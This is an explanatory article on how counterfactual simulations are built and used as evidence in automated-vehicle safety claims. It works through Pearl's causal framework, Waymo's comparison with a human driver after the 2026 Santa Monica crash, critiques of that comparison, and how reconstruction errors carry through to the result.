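# Counterfactual simulations as evidence in AI safety arguments and incident defenses

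## What a counterfactual simulation is and what it is used to show

A counterfactual simulation reruns an event or situation on a computer with one element changed, to estimate what would have happened instead. Makers of automated cars use these simulations to argue that their vehicles are safer than human drivers. Investigators, regulators and courts encounter them after a crash, when a company responds to questions of blame with a numerical estimate of how a human driver would have done. Aviation engineers and people who test AI models use similar methods. A simulation can be good evidence, but it can also be advocacy, because whoever builds it decides what to change and what to keep the same.

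In an invented crash, a car is travelling at 12 metres per second (27 mph) when a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead. The driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, covers 18 metres in that time, brakes over the last 2 metres and hits the pedestrian at 10.8 metres per second (24 mph). The car's recorder stores all of this. An analyst rebuilds the street, the car and the pedestrian in a simulator and puts in a driver who reacts in half a second. This driver covers 6 metres before braking, needs about 10.5 more to stop, and halts 3.5 metres short of the pedestrian. The analyst concludes that the car would not have hit the pedestrian if the driver had been more alert.

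### Three steps

The analyst calculated that stopping distance of 10.5 metres from the crash itself, since no instrument had recorded it. A car that slows from 12 to 10.8 metres per second over two metres is braking at about 7 metres per second squared, a figure that reflects the tyres, the brakes and the road surface on that day. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's account of counterfactuals begins with this kind of inference, from what happened back to the conditions behind it.

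Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *Causal Inference in Statistics*, divide the computation into three steps. Abduction uses the evidence to infer the background conditions. Action sets the one thing in question to its hypothetical value, overriding whatever normally determines it. Prediction computes the outcome from the altered model and the inferred background. Pearl (2019), in *Sufficient Causes*, also describes the process as updating history in light of the evidence, bending it as little as possible, and then working out what follows. In the crash, abduction supplies the braking figure and the spot where the pedestrian stepped out. Action changes only the reaction time, from 1.5 seconds to 0.5, and prediction runs the scene forward with that change.

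*Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, stresses that these steps define what a counterfactual is within a causal model. A rerun that omits one therefore answers a different question. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) shows what is lost without abduction. It studies driving world models, which are neural networks that generate video of what a car's camera would see next. In one case, a red car pulls out of a side street shortly after the rerun's starting point. Given only the footage up to that point and an instruction to accelerate, the model generated a plausible drive in which the red car never pulls out. The result is a forecast for a similar street, and it omits the event that made this case worth examining.

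Both world models the researchers tested failed to match the true alternative outcome. Supplying evidence from the rest of the recording restored much of the lost event. The reruns covered only about a second, which gives other road users little time to respond, so this fix may not work in longer ones.

### Why the answer is a probability

Write X for the thing to be changed and Y for the outcome. In reality X was x and Y was y. The symbol Yₓ′ stands for the value that Y would have taken had X been x′. What the analyst wants is then

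P(Yₓ′ = y′ | X = x, Y = y)

or, in words, the probability that the outcome would have been y′ had X been x′, given that X was in fact x and the outcome was y. In the invented crash x is the slow driver, x′ the alert one, y the collision and y′ a stop in time. Everything to the right of the bar is what was observed, and abduction is how it enters the calculation.

Pearl, Glymour and Jewell explain that an analyst can give a single definite answer only by knowing every relevant background quantity. Otherwise, many different backgrounds fit the same evidence, each with its own probability. Suppose the recorder's figure for the impact speed could be off by 0.3 metres per second either way. The inferred braking could then lie anywhere from about 5.2 to 8.4 metres per second squared. On the best estimate, a replacement driver has to react within 0.8 seconds to stop in time, but this limit could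 be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.95 seconds, depending on the braking. Attentive people also differ in how quickly they react. The analyst should therefore report the share of plausible drivers who would have reacted within the limit, averaged over the limit's plausible values, because a single outcome assumes one particular driver and road surface.

Different explanations can fit the same past behaviour but give different counterfactual answers. Better measurement of that behaviour does not remove this uncertainty. Balke and Pearl (2013), in *Counterfactual Probabilities*, give the example of Bob, who goes to 90% of the parties Ann attends and stays away from 90% of those she misses. Tonight neither is there, and we want to know how likely Bob would have been to come if Ann had. Two explanations fit his attendance record equally well. If illness or work accounts for his occasional absences,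 the answer is 90%. If he misses her parties only when he is angry with her, and then does the opposite of whatever she does, the answer is 100%, because an angry Bob would have come tonight, so he must not be angry.

Crashes have the same problem. If the recorded driver reacted late because of a phone, an attentive replacement would not have had that delay, but if low sun hid the pedestrian, the replacement would have been dazzled too. Statistics on how often drivers react late cannot show which of these happened in a particular crash.

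### One event or many

Some counterfactual claims concern a single event. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, made one about a crash in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026. It reported in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its car struck a young pedestrian at under 6 mph, and that in its model a fully attentive human driver would have hit the pedestrian at about 14 mph. Other claims concern a population, such as the claim that fatal crashes would fall if these cars replaced human drivers. Waymo's reruns of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, bear on a claim of that kind.

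Evidence for one sort of claim does not establish the other. Pearl gives the example of a game in which a player wins a dollar for correctly guessing the toss of a fair coin and loses a dollar otherwise. The chance of winning is 50% whether the player guesses heads or tails, so the average effect of choosing one over the other is zero. Yet switching the guess would change the result of every single round, so a winner can be certain that the other guess would have lost.

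Suppose that in 1,000 similar conflicts (situations in which road users will collide unless somebody brakes or steers urgently), an automated car collides 10 times and attentive humans would collide 14 times. These totals support the population claim that the car collides less often than attentive humans would. They don't show whether a human would have avoided a particular one of the car's ten collisions, because humans might have collided in all ten of those conflicts, or in none of them and in fourteen others. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell give a formula for the limits of the probability that a human would have avoided that collision, and here it returns the whole range from 0 to 1. Rerunning the collision in simulation can narrow the range, because the rerun uses the speeds and positions of that collision. But it can't replace the totals, because the same car might do worse than a human in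 conflicts that nobody chose to rerun.

Courts also distinguish between whether something can cause a harm and whether it did so in a particular case. Dawid and Musio's *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (2021) describes American litigation in which more than three thousand women claimed that Pfizer's drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. They had to show both that the drug can cause diabetes and that it had done so in their individual cases. The court left the general question open only for the highest dose, 80 mg, and found no proof of individual causation in the two cases selected for closer review. *The Probability of Causation* (2017) notes that expert testimony from epidemiologists concerns groups and is at best indirectly relevant to any one person. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) adds that even ideal population data leave a range of possible answers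 about an individual case.

Under the "but for" test, a defendant's action is a factual cause of a harm if the victim would not have suffered the same harm without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes this as the dominant test of factual cause in Anglo-American tort and criminal law. In a tort claim, the plaintiff must show that the harm, more likely than not, would not have occurred without the defendant's action. A separate requirement, proximate cause, excludes causal links that are too remote or freakish.

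### Four uses

Engineers use counterfactual simulation to predict what a safety system would achieve before it goes on sale. *Safety benefit assessment of autonomous emergency braking and steering systems* (2019) combined simulation with real-world test results to estimate how far such systems would protect cyclists and pedestrians. Researchers can also use the technique to look for failures. In *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios*, Zhou (2025) started from 143 recorded crashes between passenger cars in China and concentrated on rear-end collisions. Zhou estimated the cars' speeds from video, then had Apollo, an automated driving system from the Chinese company Baidu that does all the driving without a human, drive the rear car while the car in front followed a preset path. By recombining the speeds, gaps and braking rates found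 in the crashes, Zhou obtained 60,480 scenarios. Nearly all of them are variations on real crashes, which suits a search for weaknesses, but an estimate of benefit would also need to account for how often each variation occurs on real roads.

Counterfactual simulations are also used to estimate what an automated driving system would have done if a safety driver, a trained person who can take over during road tests, had not braked to avoid trouble. In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020) reran such takeovers from 6.1 million miles of driving around Phoenix, Arizona, in 2019, using the software that each car was running at the time. If the car's simulated path overlapped with another road user's recorded path, they replaced the recorded path with a model of how that person would have reacted. For example, if the safety driver kept the car moving,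 a driver behind might not have slowed down, but probably would have if the car had braked.

More than 99.9% of the takeovers ended without simulated contact. The rest produced 29 simulated contacts, which Waymo reported alongside 18 real ones. Five of the eight most severe events in the combined list were simulated. The simulations added to the company's own list of collisions, which is a reason to take them more seriously than a rerun that clears the company that made it. Schwall and colleagues still call them "informative, but not definitive". The count depends on a simplified model of the other road user, which gave one fixed response to each situation, although they acknowledge that differences in response time can decide whether contact occurs.

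Companies also use simulations in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A rerun can support one step of that argument, such as the claim that the car brakes in time when somebody cuts in. How strongly it supports that step depends on where the scenario came from. *The Case for Negative Data* (2025) notes that researchers have built crash simulations from the US road safety regulator's written crash reports, but expresses doubt that the results are realistic enough to support a safety claim.

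Finally, a company can use a counterfactual simulation to defend its conduct after an incident, as Waymo did in its Santa Monica statement. The company then knows the outcome before it chooses the comparison, and it has a stake in the result. In the road-test data, by contrast, Waymo applied one procedure to every takeover, including those that had bad results.

### Why people simulate, and what can go wrong

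Simulation is attractive largely because deaths are too rare on real roads to measure safety quickly, whereas a simulator can run thousands of severe conflicts overnight. American roads saw 1.26 deaths per 100 million vehicle-miles in 2023. *Simulating the Unseen* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) cites this figure to show how rarely the worst events occur. At that rate, the 6.1 million miles in Waymo's Phoenix data would produce about 0.08 deaths, so a record of no deaths over that distance is very weak evidence of safety. A fleet would have to cover roughly 240 million miles without a death before its maker could claim, with 95% confidence, a lower death rate than the average. Few developers want to wait that long, and if the cars are dangerous, people will die during the wait.

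The value of those runs as evidence depends on fidelity, which is how closely the simulation matches reality in the respects that matter to the claim. A photorealistic simulation with a wrong tyre model cannot support a claim about stopping distance. Li and colleagues argue that good simulators reproduce everyday traffic well but miss rare, dangerous situations. Simulators usually vary physical conditions independently, so a slippery road, late braking and poor visibility seldom occur together at a realistic rate. Such a simulator can match overall traffic statistics while omitting the combinations of conditions that cause fatal crashes.

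Validation means checking a simulation's predictions against real observations that were not used to build it. A counterfactual cannot be validated directly, because the alternative never happened. Zhang and colleagues could do so only by working inside a second simulator, where they could run the same world twice. Everyone else has to validate the parts, such as the brakes or the model of human reactions, and argue that the simulation is accurate when they are combined. Detailed records of real crashes would help most, but they are scarce because crashes are rare, which is also why people turned to simulation. Even SHRP2, a large American study that recorded ordinary drivers over millions of miles, captured only one to two thousand crashes, most of them minor.

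The result of a rerun depends on four choices: what to hold fixed, what to compare against, which scenarios to run and which simulator to use. In the invented crash, changing any one of them can reverse the verdict. With the approach speed held at 12 metres per second, the driver's slow reaction looked decisive, but the same driver approaching at 9 metres per second stops about half a metre short of the pedestrian. A comparison driver who reacts in one second instead of half a second still hits the pedestrian, at about 6 metres per second. If the pedestrian steps out 12 metres ahead instead of 20, even the alert driver hits them. The alert driver also hits them if the simulator sets the braking at 5 metres per second squared instead of the nearly 7 that the crash implied.

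## Stating the claim: what is changed and what is held fixed

Anyone making a counterfactual claim needs to state what changes, when the change takes effect and what stays the same. In its statement about its Santa Monica crash, Waymo specified only the change, which was replacing its software with an attentive human. The dispute that followed was largely about when the human takes over and what stays the same.

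### The crash and the two investigations

At about 8:30 on the morning of Friday 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car let a passenger out in front of an elementary school, turned left onto 24th Street and drove north, empty. Five vehicles were queuing for a stop sign in the opposite lane. A 9-year-old girl got out of the fifth, moved to the front of it and crossed quickly through the gap behind a Chevrolet Suburban. The Waymo, travelling at 17 mph, braked but struck her near its front-right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb, and reported minor injuries. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, gives these details in its preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

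The crash happened in a school zone with a 25 mph limit, about 40 feet (12 metres) past the end of another with a 15 mph limit. At 17 mph, the car was 8 mph below the limit at the crash site but 2 mph above the limit that had applied to it about two seconds before. The local writer Damien Newton, in *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary*, infers that it was probably speeding moments before the crash. The published facts don't settle this, because the NTSB has not published the car's speed at the boundary, and a car that left the slower zone at exactly 15 mph could have reached 17 mph with gentle acceleration before it had to brake. Newton also reports that the agency found no reckless behaviour, but the NTSB's account contains no such finding. In September 2026 that account was still preliminary and named no probable cause.

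Waymo published its own account five days after the crash. It said the system detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge from behind the SUV, then braked hard, from 17 mph to under 6. Waymo compared this with the 14 mph its model gave for a fully attentive human, and called the difference "a demonstration of the material safety benefit of the Waymo Driver", its automated driving system. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Senate Commerce Holds Long-Awaited AV Hearing* records that Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, repeated the comparison to a Senate committee on 4 February. ABC7 News' *Tesla, Waymo defend autonomous vehicle safety as Congress weighs federal standards* reports a narrower claim from Peña, that the system "would have reacted faster" than an attentive human.

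The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, opened a separate investigation on 28 January. According to the opening document, NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), investigators will ask whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time, with children nearby. They also plan to examine how Waymo intends the system to behave around schools, including whether it keeps to posted speed limits, and what the car did after the impact. The inquiry covers the software's general behavior as well as this crash, and includes an estimated 3,067 vehicles with the same generation of software.

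Waymo's number describes only the last second or so, after the girl came into view, whereas NHTSA's question is mainly about the approach. The car could have responded very well in that last second and still have approached too fast.

### What the comparison driver inherits

Waymo did not name the model behind its 14 mph figure, but the description fits NIEON, its published reference driver model. NIEON is a mathematical model of a human driver, used as a standard of comparison, and its name stands for a non-impaired driver with eyes always on the conflict. In 2022 Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues applied it to reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, and set out what it does and does not test.

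They divide safe driving into two parts. Conflict avoidance means driving so that conflicts do not arise, for example by leaving a longer gap, keeping to the speed limit, or slowing where something blocks the view. Collision avoidance means braking or steering urgently once a conflict has begun. To make the boundary measurable in their simulations, they counted an action as urgent if the car braked harder than half the acceleration of gravity (about 4.9 metres per second squared) or turned faster than 8.3 degrees per second.

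NIEON tests only collision avoidance. In each rerun, Waymo's software drives until the conflict begins. The modelled human then takes over the moving car at the speed the software chose, and does the responding, braking and steering from there. Scanlon and colleagues say that the model "inherits" the software's earlier behaviour, and they give the handling of blocked views as an example of what it leaves out. If Waymo used NIEON for Santa Monica, its "fully attentive human driver" took control at 17 mph, beside a queue of cars outside a school, at the moment a child appeared.

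The Chandler study included 36 potentially avoidable reruns in which the simulated Waymo had to deal with another road user's unexpected act. In 20 of these, conflict avoidance, the omitted part of driving, was enough to prevent the collision without an urgent manoeuvre. The comparison driver is credited with the same 20 because it starts from the same approach, even if real attentive people would have done worse or better in that part of the drive.

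In one of the remaining cases, the inherited speed changed the result. The original human driver was travelling just below the posted limit when another vehicle turned left across the road. The simulated Waymo approached at the limit, so the always-attentive NIEON driver did too. It could not slow below the speed at which the original driver had crashed, and its faster approach gave it a slightly higher risk of serious injury than the real driver.

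### Koopman's objection

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, argues that this kind of comparison leaves out the main way people avoid hitting children. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* (2026), he proposes as the standard a careful and competent human driver who adjusts to the risks in view, for example by slowing down near a school at drop-off time before any child steps out. A model that starts when the child becomes visible leaves out that caution, so it can make a crash look unavoidable when it was unavoidable only at the speed the car was already going.

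Koopman makes the same point about a crash six days earlier, in which a driverless car from another company, Zoox, hit the opening door of a parked vehicle. Zoox said the contact was unavoidable, but a driver who had just watched someone park on a busy shopping street might have expected the door to open, and slowed or moved over. Both companies wrote that the hazard appeared suddenly. Koopman notes that a pedestrian coming out from behind an SUV would almost inevitably appear suddenly.

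Waymo's framework depends on surprise. Scanlon and colleagues call the road user whose unexpected act starts a conflict the initiator, and the one who has to react the responder. They treat these roles as separate from legal fault. *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*, in the Santa Monica Daily Press, reports the police's preliminary view that the girl had crossed away from the crosswalk and from an on-duty crossing guard. That may affect who was at fault, but it matters little to how surprised a driver should have been. A child crossing between stopped cars is less surprising outside a school at 8:30 than on most other streets, and a driver who expects it has reason to slow.

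Koopman wrote roughly a week after the crash, and the facts that the NTSB released later support both sides. Koopman contrasts the careful human with a robot that drives obliviously at the posted limit, which poorly describes a car doing 17 mph in a 25 mph zone. On the other hand, the car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school. It then passed a line of stopped vehicles from which children might climb out, a more ordinary scene than the double-parked cars NHTSA first described. Nobody outside the investigations knows why the car was doing 17 mph. It may have slowed because of the school, or it may still have been speeding up after its turn. A published record of its speed along 24th Street would do much to settle this.

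A common objection to the careful-driver standard is that it relies on hindsight. After any crash, somebody can say that more caution would have prevented it, so a company could never clear itself. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* (2026), a newsletter essay by a supporter of automated driving, treats this as a serious objection and argues that the required caution should be written down beforehand. But it considers the objection weak in this case, because the school zone, the crossing guard and the children were all visible before the girl stepped out.

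### What can be said for Waymo's comparison

An experiment can legitimately isolate one effect. If the human model determined both speed and braking, either could make the impact gentler, and engineers trying to improve the software's emergency response would not know which had done so. Fixing the approach removes that ambiguity. Scanlon and colleagues state the limit in their abstract and again in their discussion, where they say that testing conflict avoidance would require an additional model.

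The comparison driver also sets a demanding standard. Its attention never lapses, and Scanlon and colleagues describe it as a driver "that does not exist in the human population". Real parents on a school run look at phones and talk to children in the back seat. The inherited speed may also favour the modelled human, who would be travelling at 17 mph even if most drivers pass that queue at 22 mph. In KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, a University of San Francisco academic named Riggs says that Waymo's cars follow the speed limit, unlike many people in school zones, and that a faster impact would have been much more severe.

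These points support a claim about how the car responded once the girl appeared, but Waymo claimed more. It said that the human would have been "in this same situation" without mentioning that its own software had chosen the car's speed in that situation, and it presented the result as a benefit of the whole driving system. The published study avoids that broader claim.

### A worked example

Some simple arithmetic shows how much depends on the approach speed. The example is illustrative: Waymo has not published a response time or a braking rate for this crash, so the values here are assumptions. Suppose that the human brakes at 7.5 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road, and takes 0.9 seconds to respond. Write v for the approach speed, t for the response time, a for the braking rate and d for the distance to the girl when the response time starts. The driver covers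 a distance vt before braking, and hits her at a speed u given by

u² = v² − 2a(d − vt)

If the right-hand side is zero or less, the car stops in time. Waymo's statement gives v as 17 mph (7.60 metres per second) and u as 14 mph (6.26 metres per second). Solving for d gives about 8.1 metres, of which the driver uses 6.8 responding and 1.2 braking. Holding d at that value, we can calculate what happens if the same driver approaches at other speeds. The right-hand column repeats the calculation for a driver who responds more slowly, in 1.2 seconds. For that driver to hit the girl at 14 mph, she must have been farther away at the start, at about 10.4 metres.

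| Approach speed | Impact speed, 0.9 s response | Impact speed, 1.2 s response |
|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | 14 mph | 14 mph |
| 16 mph | 12 mph | 11 mph |
| 15 mph | 8 mph | 7 mph |
| 14 mph | 4 mph | stops short |
| 13 mph | stops short | stops short |

Approaching 2 mph slower, at the limit that applied 40 feet earlier, reduces the impact speed from 14 mph to about 8. The first driver stops short of the girl at approach speeds below 13.8 mph, and the second at speeds below 14.3 mph. These thresholds are close because both drivers must reproduce Waymo's 14 mph impact speed, so a longer response time implies a longer distance, and their effects on the threshold nearly cancel. The braking rate also has little effect. With a 0.9-second response time, the threshold stays between 13.4 and 14.0 mph for any braking rate from 6 to 8.3 metres per second squared (the most that the published NIEON model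 allows). A reader can therefore test the effect of approach speed without knowing Waymo's unpublished inputs, as long as the 14 mph figure is right.

By the same arithmetic, a car braking at this rate has to start about 0.3 seconds sooner to hit the girl at 6 mph instead of 14. That is a real benefit, and a distracted driver would have lost far more than 0.3 seconds. But the slower-reacting human would also hit her at 6 mph after approaching at a little over 14 mph instead of 17, so in this example driving about two and a half miles per hour slower reduces the impact speed as much as the software's quicker response does.

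A simulation can also combine the two advantages, giving the automated car its own response time, as implied by its braking from 17 mph to 6, and a slower approach. The car then stops short from any speed below about 16 mph under either set of assumptions. This comparison involves no human driver and comes closest to what NHTSA is asking. If the real distances were similar to these, a car with Waymo's response time travelling at 15 mph would not have hit her.

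The example treats the girl as a fixed obstacle. In reality she came from the car's left and the car struck her near its right headlight, so she had already crossed most of its width. A car arriving a fraction of a second later might have missed her, and one arriving earlier would have hit her more squarely. Including her movement would therefore probably help the slower driver, unless she had frozen on seeing the car.

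### When the rerun starts

In a crash this short, the result can depend on the moment from which response time is counted. The driver with a 0.9-second response time, travelling at 17 mph, hits the girl at 14 mph. Starting the clock 0.2 seconds earlier lowers the impact speed to 9 mph, while starting it 0.2 seconds later means the driver hits her at 17 mph without having braked.

Scanlon and colleagues describe how NIEON's response timing depends on human annotators, who follow written guidelines to mark when the surprising evidence begins and when it is complete. A statistical model then predicts the response from those marks. With a child emerging from behind an SUV, the first mark might go at the first glimpse of her, and the second at the point where she is clearly not going to stop. Two careful annotators could easily differ by a tenth of a second, which makes a difference of about 2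 mph in this case. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, has called on Waymo to release video that includes what the girl was doing before she emerged, according to Axios' *Robot vs. human*. If any part of her was visible earlier, over a bonnet or through a window, an attentive human's response should be timed from that earlier point.

An analyst who wants to include conflict avoidance has to start the rerun much earlier, perhaps when the car turned onto 24th Street and the queue came into view, so that the replacement driver chooses a speed for the street. Koopman goes back further, telling Axios that a careful driver might have taken a different route. But a different route doesn't test driving ability, because any driver on another street, even a drunk one, would have missed the girl. Koopman's suggestion may still be good advice for a company planning its routes, and Waymo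 can hardly object that the street was outside its plans. In its crash report, reproduced as Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), Waymo recorded the car as within its operational design domain, the places and conditions in which an automated system is designed to work.

Timing causes a similar problem even on the same street. A driver who pulled away from the stop sign five seconds later would probably have missed her as well, however carelessly they drove. To address this, Scanlon and colleagues let the simulated Waymo drive its own approach, then synchronised the two road users so that they still converged on the original collision point. Similarly, in the worked example, the girl steps out when the car is the same distance away, whatever its speed. Without such a rule, the result of a rerun that starts well before the collision depends mostly on chance timing.

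The further back the rerun starts, the more the analyst has to assume about what the replacement driver would have done. For a question about caution, a reasonable starting point is the first moment the driver could have noticed the reason to slow down. Before then, a careful driver has nothing to respond to, and a rerun that starts later already includes the disputed speed.

### What Waymo has released

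The public has the car's two speeds, the 14 mph figure and Waymo's description of the model as peer-reviewed. Peer review of a method doesn't check how someone applied it to a later crash. Waymo's statement gives no response time, braking rate, starting moment or margin of error for this crash, and The Robot Report called the figure difficult to verify because the company had released no video. *Written Testimony* (Peña, 2026), prepared for the Senate, reports that Waymo's cars have had twelve times fewer injury-causing crashes with pedestrians than human drivers over the same mileage, but does not mention the girl or the calculation.

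NHTSA has asked Waymo for much more. Its questions cover how Waymo sets speed limits in school zones and how the cars detect children and groups of children. The agency also requested every simulation or analysis relating to the incidents under investigation, including drafts, and video of the 30 seconds before contact, along with the car's speed and planned path. The public copy of Waymo's reply includes the questions, but the answers are blank. NHTSA may therefore have everything it needs to check the 14 mph figure, but nobody outside the agency and Waymo can repeat the calculation. The worked example can show only what follows if the figure is right.

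### Writing the claim

A usable claim names the change, the moment it takes effect and everything held fixed. Waymo's could have read like this, with the blanks filled in:

> A model of an always-attentive human replaces the automated driving system from the moment the girl first became visible past the Suburban. The model responds in __ seconds and brakes at up to __ metres per second squared. The car's starting position and speed (17 mph), the dry road, the other vehicles and the girl's recorded path stay the same. The simulated car hits her at 14 mph, with a plausible range of __ to __ mph.

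A reader can see from this that the human did not choose the 17 mph, and that the girl follows her recorded path even though a different driver is now approaching her. Someone might challenge the assumption that she would still take that path.

A claim that addressed NHTSA's question would change something else, and sooner:

> The same automated driving system keeps the car below __ mph from the moment it turns onto 24th Street until it has passed the queue. The sensors, response time and braking stay the same, and the girl steps out when the car is the same distance from her. The car stops __ metres short of her, or hits her at __ mph.

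The list of what is held fixed should not include anything the replacement would have decided after the change took effect. Checking for this catches most mistakes. In the first claim, speed belongs on the list because the human takes over only when the girl appears. It does not belong there if the claim is about a human driving the whole trip, because that human would have chosen a speed for the street. Waymo's sentence about the safety benefit of its driver is a claim of this second kind, so a rerun that begins with the girl already in view cannot support it.

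## Reconstructing the event and its uncertainty

Before rerunning a crash in simulation, analysts have to work out where each road user was, how fast each was moving, how hard the car could brake and when one person could first see the other. An automated car may have logged most of this many times a second, while an ordinary crash may leave only skid marks and a police report.

### Sources and their errors

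An automated car's sensor log is the fullest source because it tracks the surrounding road users as well as the car, but the company holding the log is often the one under investigation. In March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving system killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), investigators built their timeline from a playback that Uber supplied. They checked the car's motion against separate modules that Volvo, the car's manufacturer, had installed, and the two records agreed. To check the pedestrian's movements, they had only camera footage that showed her for the last two seconds.

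Ordinary cars usually carry an event data recorder, which saves the speed, braking and throttle position from the seconds before a crash. *Accuracy of 2016-2022 EDRs in IIHS Crash Tests* (2024) compared recorders from 15 brands with laboratory instruments and found the recorded speeds accurate to within about 4%. Errors can be larger under hard braking, when the wheels slip. American rules have required five seconds of data at only two samples a second, so a car travelling at 12 metres per second (27 mph) covers 6 metres between samples. The NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) acknowledges that five seconds was often too short to capture the critical manoeuvres at intersections. New cars will have to save 20 seconds at ten samples a second, but most manufacturers have until September 2031 to comply fully. Even then, the required data will not include the pedestrian's position.

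An analyst can measure a car's speed from video by marking where its tyres touch the road in successive frames, converting the marks to distances using something of known size on the road, and dividing by the elapsed time. In *ForeSpeed*, Iuliani, Sawyer and colleagues (2025) describe an exercise set by the Netherlands Forensic Institute in which the car was travelling at 81 km/h. Two frames gave an estimate of 82 km/h, plus or minus 26 km/h. Five frames gave nearly the same estimate, with a margin of about 9 km/h. Iuliani and colleagues work for the company that makes the software, but the margin of error matters more here than the accuracy, and the margin they report is wide. *Uncertainty Introduced by Image Projection in Video-Based Reconstructions of Vehicle Positions* (2024) concludes that no single percentage error applies to all video, because a pixel near the horizon covers far more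 road than one close to the camera. In *Stationary and Moving Camera Video Analysis Compared to Known Reference System*, Simacek (2021) found larger errors from a moving dashboard camera than from a fixed one.

Investigators can estimate a car's speed from its skid marks with the formula v = √(2as), where s is the length of the skid and a is the braking rate. The braking rate is the coefficient of friction between tyre and road multiplied by the acceleration of gravity. Davis (2001), in *Using Bayesian Networks to Identify the Causal Effect of Speeding*, takes the coefficient to be anywhere from 0.45, for dry asphalt polished by traffic, to 1.0, for new dry concrete. With that range, a 20-metre skid could mean a speed anywhere from 30 to 44 mph. An investigator who knows the surface, or skids a similar car on it, can narrow the range considerably.

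Police reports are the weakest source for reconstructing a crash. *Factors related to severe single-vehicle tree crashes* notes that official statistics mostly lack both driving speed and impact speed. Officers also miss causes that leave little trace. *Estimating Uncoded Crash Factors with Tabular Foundation and System One Models* (2026) cites research that found nearly three times as many sleep-related crash involvements as police had recorded, and notes that the Texas instructions treat contributing factors as the investigator's opinion. Anyone simulating a crash from such a report has to assume how the vehicles moved. *Ozone* (2026), which describes a research platform that does this, calls the result a "plausible sequence" and keeps it separate from the reported facts. Several sequences may fit one report, and a replacement driver might avoid the crash in only some of them.

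### How an error reaches the result

The formula from the Santa Monica example, u² = v² − 2a(d − vt), shows how these errors affect the impact speed u. In the invented crash from the start (approach speed v of 12 metres per second, distance d of 20 metres, braking rate a of 7 metres per second squared), a driver with a response time t of one second hits the pedestrian at 13 mph. The table changes one input at a time.

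| Error in the reconstruction | Resulting impact speed |
|---|---|
| None | 13 mph |
| Approach speed 4% lower or higher | 8 or 16 mph |
| Pedestrian 1 metre farther away or nearer | 9 or 15 mph |
| Pedestrian visible 0.1 seconds earlier or later | 9 or 16 mph |

A 4% error in the approach speed, which is normal for a good recorder, becomes an error of roughly 30% in the impact speed. The formula gives the square of the impact speed, and when that square is small, a modest change in it changes the speed a lot. Results are therefore least certain when the comparison driver almost stops in time, which is also when people are most likely to argue about whether the crash was avoidable.

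Errors can also partly cancel. The figures in the table apply if the 20 metres was measured separately, for instance from marks on the road. If the analyst instead calculated the distance by multiplying the recorded speed by the time the pedestrian was in view, a car going faster than recorded must also have started farther away. The same 4% error then moves the result only between 11 and 14 mph. Varying speed and distance independently in such a case overstates the uncertainty.

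Davis applied this kind of reasoning to eight real collisions between cars and pedestrians on roads with a 60 km/h limit. He gave each unknown quantity a range, then updated those ranges using the skid marks, the distance the pedestrian was thrown, and the severity of the injuries. Using the updated ranges, he calculated the probability that the car would have stopped in time if it had been travelling at 60 km/h. The probabilities ranged from 3% to 76% and summed to 3.8, the expected number of collisions that obeying the limit would have prevented.

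Davis also compared two conventional methods that use a single value for each input. The first implied that three of the eight collisions would not have happened at the speed limit, and the second implied that one would not have. They disagreed about collisions 3 and 7, in which the car stopped in time under the first method but hit the pedestrian at 8 and 11 km/h under the second. Davis put the probability of avoidance in those two at 65% and 63%. In collision 5, the car hit the pedestrian at 14 km/h under both methods, but he put the probability of avoidance at 55%. A court shown only one method's result could have mistaken it for a settled fact.

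### When the safety driver takes over

Reruns of safety-driver takeovers, which supplied 29 of the 47 contacts in Waymo's Phoenix data, start from much better information. For each takeover, Schwall and colleagues gave the simulator the recorded sensor data and the car's position, orientation, speed and acceleration at the moment the human intervened, so they didn't have to infer the approach speed from marks on the road. They then ran the driving software itself for only the next few seconds, which gave small errors little time to grow.

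Some of the event still has to be modelled. The sensors recorded the view from the path that the human drove, so the recording matches the simulated car's view less well as that car moves away from the path. Other people's reactions also need a model. In one event, a car was coming the wrong way down the Waymo's lane late at night. Schwall and colleagues assumed that its driver was too impaired or tired to react, so in the simulation the Waymo braked to a stop and the other car hit it at 29 mph. That assumption may well be right, but the driver's state of mind isn't in the logs. They also acknowledge that the opposite error is possible, because an event simulated without contact might really have ended in a collision if the other driver had been distracted.

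In this case, both the assumption and the exercise as a whole made Waymo's record look worse. Of the 18 contacts that kept their real outcomes, 14 were rear-end collisions and only one was an angled collision, which is typical of crossing and turning traffic. The simulations added 14 more angled collisions. Without them, Waymo's record would have consisted mostly of other drivers hitting its cars from behind, because its safety drivers had been preventing the other kinds of collision. Waymo also replaced two real contacts with simulated versions that were moderately worse.

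The total of 29 still depends on Waymo's reaction models. Counting the overlapping paths that the modelled reactions turned into near misses would show how much it depends on them.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

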